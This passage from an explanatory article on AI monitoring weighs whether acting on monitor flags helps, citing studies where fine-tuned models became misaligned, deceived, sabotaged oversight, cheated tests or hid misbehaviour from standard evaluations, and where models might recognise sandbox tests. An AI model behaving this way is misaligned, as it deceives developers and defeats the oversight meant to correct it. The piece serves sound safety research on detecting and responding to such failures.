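| Change in share of issues solved | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Extra tokens used | 18% | 44% |

The alarms and every measure of how well the monitor predicts failure are the same in both columns. Restarting from scratch prevents only about as many failures as it causes, because a fresh attempt at a solved problem sometimes fails. Keeping the edits protects most of the good runs but takes more computation.

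Correcting the agent mid-run worked less reliably. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger model send the agent advice, the share of issues solved rose by 4.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B but fell by 3.2 for the more capable Qwen3.6-27B. A developer who replaces the agent's model may therefore have to test again whether intervening helps, even if the monitor still works.

### Correcting the activations directly

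If a probe can find the direction in the activations that corresponds to an error, a more direct response is to steer the model away from that direction, which might prevent the error.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step of reasoning, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. They then tried four ways of using the probe's signal on this model and on a 7-billion-parameter version.

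- They subtracted the error direction from the activations as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- They generated 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave the smaller model 62% correct answers, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems.
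- They asked the models to revise their answers. Accuracy fell by 3 points when they did this for every problem, and rose by only 1 point when they did it just for wrong answers.
- They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and to zero when they blended the two sets of activations equally.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not control it. The probe may also have chosen poorly among 12 solutions because it had mostly learned which problems are hard. But wrong solutions scored higher on average than correct ones to the same problem, so the probe had learned something about individual attempts, though apparently not enough to pick the best one.

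In one of their results, however, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 15 attempts, so the gain would be two correct answers.

A medical study found a similar gap between detecting and correcting errors. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards.

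The best correction method shifted the activations towards those of hazards the model had recognised. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five and made five wrong. Another method amplified the 20 internal features most strongly associated with hazards and changed none of the answers for hazardous cases. In a different model, changing the activations for medical concepts corrected 17 missed hazards and made 25 correct answers wrong, about the same as changing random concepts.

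By the break-even rule, the best method is worth using on hazardous cases when the model misses more than about 20% of them, and it missed 55%. But these counts leave out the 256 harmless cases, where the method could produce false alarms. The 55% may also be too high. The main analysis identified recognised hazards by searching the model's answers for keywords, and a refined search raised their share from 45% to 73%. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to send cases to a person instead of trying to correct the model.

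Correcting the state can also fail to prevent harm because the state did not cause it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes an experiment that planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems. A probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 on all five model variants, but its AUROC for predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer was 0.47 to 0.53, which is about chance. Widespread overdiagnosis would produce the same pattern of accurate detection without prediction of harm.

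They then tried three responses on 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Telling the model to recheck its work changed nothing. Regenerating the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers and spoiled 16 correct ones. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score corrected four and spoiled one. Regenerating has a slightly better net gain (five answers against three), but reporting only that would hide how many fewer correct answers sampling spoiled. A developer who cares about not breaking good runs would prefer sampling for that reason, even though it takes much more computation.

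Steering more often does not seem to solve the problem. *ChainSearch* (2026), which studied steering on a synthetic reasoning task, found that more frequent intervention changed more answers, but mainly by making more of them worse.

### Restoring robot runs

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how useful an alarm was by restoring simulated robot runs and trying different responses from the same moment. They saved the state of the simulator and the robot's control model every 8 or 10 steps. From each restored state, they either let the robot continue or had it first perform a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, released any object it was gripping, and pulled back its arm. They ran 128,340 continuations in total.

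For one control model, OpenVLA-OFT, 66 runs failed on the main test. The researchers called a state recoverable if the robot had at least a 50% chance of completing the task from it. Only 14 of the failed runs contained a recoverable state if the robot simply continued, while 34 did if it could also use the recovery routine. In the other 32, neither response gave the robot that chance from any saved state, however early the alarm came. The routine reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable state when the researchers made the robot's movements less reliable.

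The researchers also calculated what was gained and lost by stopping the robot and starting again. All the failures in the study were timeouts at step 220, so stopping early saved time but did not prevent damage. They assumed that one reset was equivalent to ten typical successful runs. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped moving caught 88% of the failures, at step 133 on average. Each correct alarm therefore saved about 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets. Each false alarm made the robot start again when it would have succeeded anyway, which wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets and cancelled the savings from about 14 correct alarms.

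Failures made up only 14% of runs, so the highest acceptable false alarm rate for this monitor was just 1.01% of successful runs. Its actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had set the threshold for 5%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only about 3%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the usual ways of judging a monitor with its effect on costs. The real monitors did better on detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 corresponding cost comparisons showed that a monitor was better than never intervening. The comparisons overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

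A monitor that reads the control model's activations did especially badly on the main test, where its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% instead of the intended 5%. It did better when failures were more common, lowering costs in three of six tests on the less reliable robots. The best result came when 34% of runs failed.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed losses. If a failed run broke the robot or injured someone, stopping it would prevent a far greater loss than 87 steps, and the developer could accept many more false alarms.

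### Lighter and heavier responses

A developer can choose a response that suits the monitor. The table uses the 5,550 flags from the coding agent's middle threshold and invented values for r and d.

| Response | r | d | Break-even point | False reports prevented | Good runs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag and watch | 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Add a warning to the agent's instructions | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% | 180 | 495 |
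| Have a person check the report before sending it | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4% | 300 | 99 |
| Stop the run | 1 | 1 | 50% | 600 | 4,950 |

With a positive predictive value of 10.8%, the human check is the only response that prevents false reports more often than it spoils good runs. But the rule doesn't count the time spent checking. If each check takes five minutes, the 5,550 checks take about 460 hours, or an hour and a half for each false report prevented. Watching prevents nothing by itself, but it takes little effort and can lead to a stronger response if a later reading is worse. Surgeons took the same approach to the infants' adrenal masses described earlier.

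A mild response limits the damage from a poor flag but doesn't make the flag useful. In *RESCUE*, using the recovery routine instead of a full reset reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the main tests no monitor was clearly better than leaving the robot alone.

Choosing a light response for a moderate risk score and a heavy one for a high score can go wrong, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They restored agents to saved states in simulated household tasks and compared continuing, handing the task to an expert, and giving up. Among states with a predicted failure probability above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. These two kinds of state were mixed together across the range of scores, so no threshold could separate them.

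The researchers then kept the same inputs and type of predictor but trained it to predict how useful the expert would be instead of whether the agent would fail. The average loss compared with always choosing the best action fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1. Making the original failure probabilities more accurate would not have helped in the same way, because the states would have stayed in the same order.

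They also tested the approach on 300 new tasks, which a controller could hand over to GPT-5.4. A controller that responded to predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the results of intervening handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. The advantage was small on two tests of question answering and maths, where the only available response was to have the same model check its work. Even on the household tasks, the better controller scored only slightly higher than it would have by giving up immediately.

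This suggests training an activation monitor to predict whether a response to a flag would help, as well as whether the target state is present. The developer would get the training data by continuing flagged runs both with and without each response.

### A randomised trial of monitoring

Restored runs show what a response does in a sandbox. To find out whether monitoring prevents harm in ordinary use, the developer can randomly assign tasks to be monitored or not. Randomizing tasks is better than randomizing individual runs if an agent often retries the same task, because a warning in one attempt could affect the next.

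The trial should compare harm over all tasks in each group, including those without a flag. A task stays in its assigned group even if the monitor crashes or an engineer ignores the alarm, since both would happen in real use. The people who judge the outcomes should not know which group a task belongs to. The developer also needs to count lost work in both groups, including good runs spoiled by a response, delays, review hours and extra computation.

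Such a trial has to be large when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of the coding agent's runs would end in a false report without monitoring, the monitor flags 60% of these in time, and the response prevents the false report in 30% of those flagged. Monitoring then lowers the rate from 1% to 0.82%. A trial would need about 44,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

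Randomising the flags is more efficient. The monitor reads every run, and a random half of the flagged runs get the response. Both groups then have the same mix of slow and fast states, and time is measured from the flag in both, so neither lead time nor length bias can produce a false benefit. In the example, this requires about 1,250 flags in each group, from roughly 45,000 runs in total.

But randomising flags can miss harm that monitoring causes elsewhere. If engineers trust the monitor and stop reading unflagged reports, more false reports may get through. This would affect both halves of the flagged runs equally or not at all, so only a comparison with unmonitored tasks would reveal it. A developer with enough tasks could use both methods, first randomly assigning tasks to be monitored or not, then randomising flags within the monitored group.

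After the trial, the developer should keep withholding the response from a random share of low-stakes flags. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the flags still predict harm after a model update. With 5,550 flags and a 10% share, 555 runs would continue without a response, and about 60 would end in a false report. The response would have prevented about 18 of these, but the developer could estimate the positive predictive value to within about 2.6 percentage points.

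### What a screening trial can show

The European prostate cancer trial illustrates why results should include both harm and the burden of preventing it. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Mansson, 2025) reports on 162,236 men aged 55 to 69, whom researchers randomly assigned to be offered repeated PSA tests or not to be invited. After 23 years, the group offered screening had 13% fewer deaths from prostate cancer and 30% more diagnoses of it than the other group.

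So screening prevented deaths and also caused overdiagnosis. Deaths fell by 0.22 percentage points, which is one death prevented for every 456 men invited. Neither survival among diagnosed men nor the number of extra diagnoses could have shown this reduction.

The balance between benefit and overdiagnosis improved with time. After 16 years, the trial had prevented one death for every 628 men invited and every 18 extra diagnoses. By 23 years, it had prevented one for every 456 men invited and every 12 extra diagnoses. A trial of AI monitoring could likewise underestimate the benefit if it ended before slow harms appeared.

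The benefit also depends on continued screening. Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025) quotes Anssi Auvinen, a principal investigator of the trial, as saying that the effect starts to fade once screening stops and largely disappears within nine years. The university also reports that biopsies found cancer in only 24% of the men with raised PSA levels at their first test. Most of these men therefore had an invasive test without having the disease, and counts of deaths and diagnoses don't include that burden.

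### When the harm would be catastrophic

Some developers want early flags because they fear that an AI system could help build a weapon or escape human control. They could object that nobody should leave such a flag without a response in order to collect data. That is right, and the break-even rule supports it. If one harm is as bad as H spoiled runs, intervening pays when

v > d / (H × r + d).

With r = 0.3, d = 0.1 and H = 10,000, the break-even point is about 1 in 30,000. A developer who thinks a flag means even a small chance of catastrophe should act on it without waiting for a trial.

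But high stakes can't make up for a response that doesn't work. If r is 0, the break-even point is 100% whatever H is. An ineffective response could even make a catastrophe more likely if people relied on it instead of a better safeguard. Stopping an agent can also do harm, for instance if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records.

The argument from high stakes can also justify too much. In the coding-agent example, 400 of the 94,450 unflagged runs end in harm, or about 1 in 240. If each harm were as bad as 10,000 spoiled runs, the rule would favour intervening in every run, flagged or not, and the monitor would have no role in the decision. To justify using the monitor, the developer has to show that intervening does more good in flagged runs than in unflagged ones.

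Japan extended neuroblastoma screening to infants across the country before a controlled study had been done, when waiting for one would have seemed reckless. With no comparison group, doctors treated many infants without knowing whether it helped, and later studies in Quebec and Germany suggest that it did not.

An AI developer can test responses to dangerous flags while still responding to every one. The developer could pause the run immediately after each flag, then randomly choose between two responses that both seem safe, such as review by one expert or by two. This would show which response works better, but not whether either is better than doing nothing. The burden of false alarms, d, is easy to measure in real use because almost all flagged runs will be harmless.

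Measuring r for a catastrophe is harder. If the harm occurs once in a million runs, a trial would need about 47 million runs in each group to detect that monitoring had halved the rate. Developers can instead stage harmful attempts in a sandbox, with fake credentials or a fake weapons request, and measure how often the response stops them. A model that recognises the test may behave differently, and a response that stops a staged attempt could fail against a real one. Comparing sandbox results with real use for less serious harms would show whether the sandbox overestimates r, at least for harms common enough to count.

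## Apply the same tests to flags raised while a model is being trained

A developer can also monitor a model during training and flag the model itself, usually at a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through). The target state is then a lasting change in the model, and the harm is misbehavior when the trained model is used.

Most research on such flags concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Most of this disappeared when the training prompts explained that the flawed code was for a security course. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026)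 points out that the measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind this at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits each activation vector h into features people can interpret separately. In a simple version,

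z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where z lists the strength of every feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the features. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zₖ.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in the activations. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

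The OpenAI autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

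The rise in this feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but the researchers had chosen the feature using many of the same models and questions, which makes the result less impressive. However, they report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the feature. They also note that this was an easy case because they already knew which behaviour to look for.

The early-warning result comes from fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of incorrect ones. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, for both code and health advice. At that share, the misalignment score on the behavioural test was 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

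This difference is not a lead time, because the 5% and 25% models are separate and nobody observed the first turning into the second. The 5% model may have misbehaved in ways the test missed, or it might have started to misbehave with more training. Or the internal change may have been real but harmless, in which case flagging it would be overdiagnosis.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

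There is good evidence that standard tests can miss misbehaviour in models trained on such mixtures. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3% were misaligned. Even with 5% insecure code, the model gave some misaligned answers to prompts of this kind.

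Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code instead of chat, so their 5% model may have been different. But Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when the good and bad examples had the same form. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained fish, and only the fish recipes were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The toxic persona feature may therefore have risen no earlier than the misaligned behaviour, but before anyone ran a test sensitive enough to detect that behaviour.

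In another of the OpenAI experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheats on its tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. Narrower tests then showed more deception, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. A flag would have been useful, but the misbehaviour had already begun.

Test sensitivity also matters after retraining. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples and also got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python format, however, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. A developer who repeated only the standard test could think the retraining had worked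 completely.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, don't require an autoencoder. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines one as a difference between two averages. The developer names a trait such as "evil", has the model answer questions while showing the trait and while suppressing it, and computes

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it).

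During training, the monitor measures how far the activations on a fixed set of prompts have moved in the direction of v. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on these vectors, Chen and colleagues showed that the vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. Such a prediction need not be early, because if researchers measure both the shift and the behaviour in finished models, even a perfect correlation doesn't show which came first.

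*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* did measure the timing. Its monitor, mentioned earlier, tracks seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 36 training runs, tested behaviour every ten steps, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They also rebuilt the "evil" persona vector for comparison.

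| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven-trait monitor was accurate but rarely early. Of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised a flag before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps.

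Even these timings are rough, because each checkpoint answered only 72 questions. If all the answers could be scored, five misaligned ones would put a checkpoint over the threshold. A model with a true rate of 4% misaligned answers would cross it by chance about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would stay below it about 31% of the time. A larger test could make the apparent onset earlier or later.

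Some of the persona vector's many false positives may have been early warnings, as were all five false positives from the seven-trait monitor. Others may reflect ordinary effects of training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 models fine-tuned for different traits and found that about half the size of each activation shift lay along an axis common to all of them. The trait-space researchers checked for such effects by training models on either dangerous or harmless advice about extreme sports. In one model, the harmless advice shifted the activations 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, although no model trained on harmless advice gave misaligned answers more than 0.46% of the time. The seven-trait monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints in this test.

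Two monitors for the same persona can also measure different things. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a misalignment direction in an open model and built a second one with Chen and colleagues' procedure. Adding either direction made a model misbehave, but the two overlapped only modestly.

### Forecasts from the first steps

Nadaf tried to forecast misalignment from the first training step. The forecast measures how much that step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. Across groups of test questions, it correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes Nadaf measured up to 375 steps later.

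This early correlation mostly shows which questions any fine-tuning easily shifts. It does not show which models will misbehave. When a judge rated the models' actual answers, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned after training on the same code with an educational explanation, which was supposed to be the harmless comparison. A developer who relied on the forecast would have worried more about the wrong model.

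In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce another proposed warning sign, a sudden change of direction in the weights being trained. They found one such change around step 200, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and many similar peaks appeared later in training. Safe financial advice also seemed to correct a misaligned model within 40 examples and protect it against more bad advice, but the protection disappeared once they made the safe answers as short as the bad ones. They studied only one 14-billion-parameter model, so other models might give clearer signals.

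### Following flagged models

The trait-space study comes closest to a follow-up of flagged models, because training continued after each flag. The seven-trait monitor flagged 24 training runs, all of which became dangerous, and none of the 12 that stayed safe. But the 24 runs came from only eight combinations of model and dataset. If those eight are the independent cases, up to 31% of flagged combinations could be harmless even though none in the sample were. Most of the datasets also had clear effects. Overdiagnosis is more likely with mixtures like Wang and colleagues' 5% mixture, where the internal change is present but the outcome is uncertain.

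A better follow-up would concentrate on those mixtures. The developer could choose seven shares of incorrect data between 0% and 75% and fine-tune 30 copies of the model at each share, using different random seeds to vary the choice and order of examples. As when following single runs, the monitor would record its flags silently, and the judges would not know which copies were flagged. The developer would set the monitor's threshold using separate, harmless training runs. Every copy, flagged or not, would train to a length chosen in advance and then go through any further training it would normally get before release.

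At every checkpoint, the developer would give all copies the same behavioural test, which would include prompts that resemble the training data. They would then compare flagged and unflagged copies trained on the same data mixture. Otherwise, a monitor that only detects the share of bad data could look like a good predictor.

The developer could find out how much the outcome depends on chance by restoring a flagged checkpoint and finishing its training several times, with the remaining examples in a different order each time. This is equivalent to branching, and the overdiagnosis rate is again an expected value.

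### Few models and many kinds of misbehaviour

If 20 copies receive a flag and five later misbehave, the estimated overdiagnosis rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91%. Asking each copy another 10,000 questions would hardly narrow that interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only 20 copies. A developer studying flagged runs of a single model might collect thousands of cases for the cost of a few fine-tuned copies.

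Seeds can change the result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. The two consistent cases had 235 and 671 billion parameters, so a follow-up on small, cheap copies could miss a problem that appears in the full-sized model. (Small models do become misaligned on other data, such as the harmful advice in the trait-space study.)

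Harm is also harder to define, because no test log records whether a model has become broadly malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a low rate can hide a large shift in one kind of behaviour. A developer should therefore name several specific harms in advance and report each separately.

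The number of answers sampled also affects when misalignment appears to begin. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that it emerges late, after a model has learned most of its task. They used 720 answers per model to find the last checkpoint at which a model was not significantly worse than one trained on secure code. With fewer answers, the same gradual decline would reach significance later, so some of the delay may come from the test.

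### The cost of a wrong decision

If a developer retrains a model that would have been harmless, they lose computing time, delay the release and may lose some of what the model had learned. These losses can be minor for a small fine-tuning job. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping before misalignment became detectable kept 93% of the task learning on average, and 75% in the worst case. Repeating the full training of a large model would cause far greater losses.

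The harm from a missed warning grows with the model's use. A fault that adds one harmful answer per 10,000 requests produces 10,000 harmful answers over 100 million requests. A developer can therefore accept more overdiagnosis during training than when stopping single runs, provided the response to the flag works.

An intervention that reduces misalignment in a finished model may not do so during training. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from one finished model, the share of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. But when they steered models away from that direction during training on bad medical advice, the share rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Steering in random directions did not have this effect. Training against a monitor can also change what the monitor measures. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu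 and Qu (2026) found that misalignment could return during long training even while they penalised the features linked to it.

The easiest response to a flag is to run a larger behavioural test, which is how the trait-space researchers suggest using their monitor. But if the flag came before the behaviour, the test will find nothing. The developer should then keep the flagged checkpoint and repeat the test as training continues, because a single clean result is consistent with both an early warning and an overdiagnosis.
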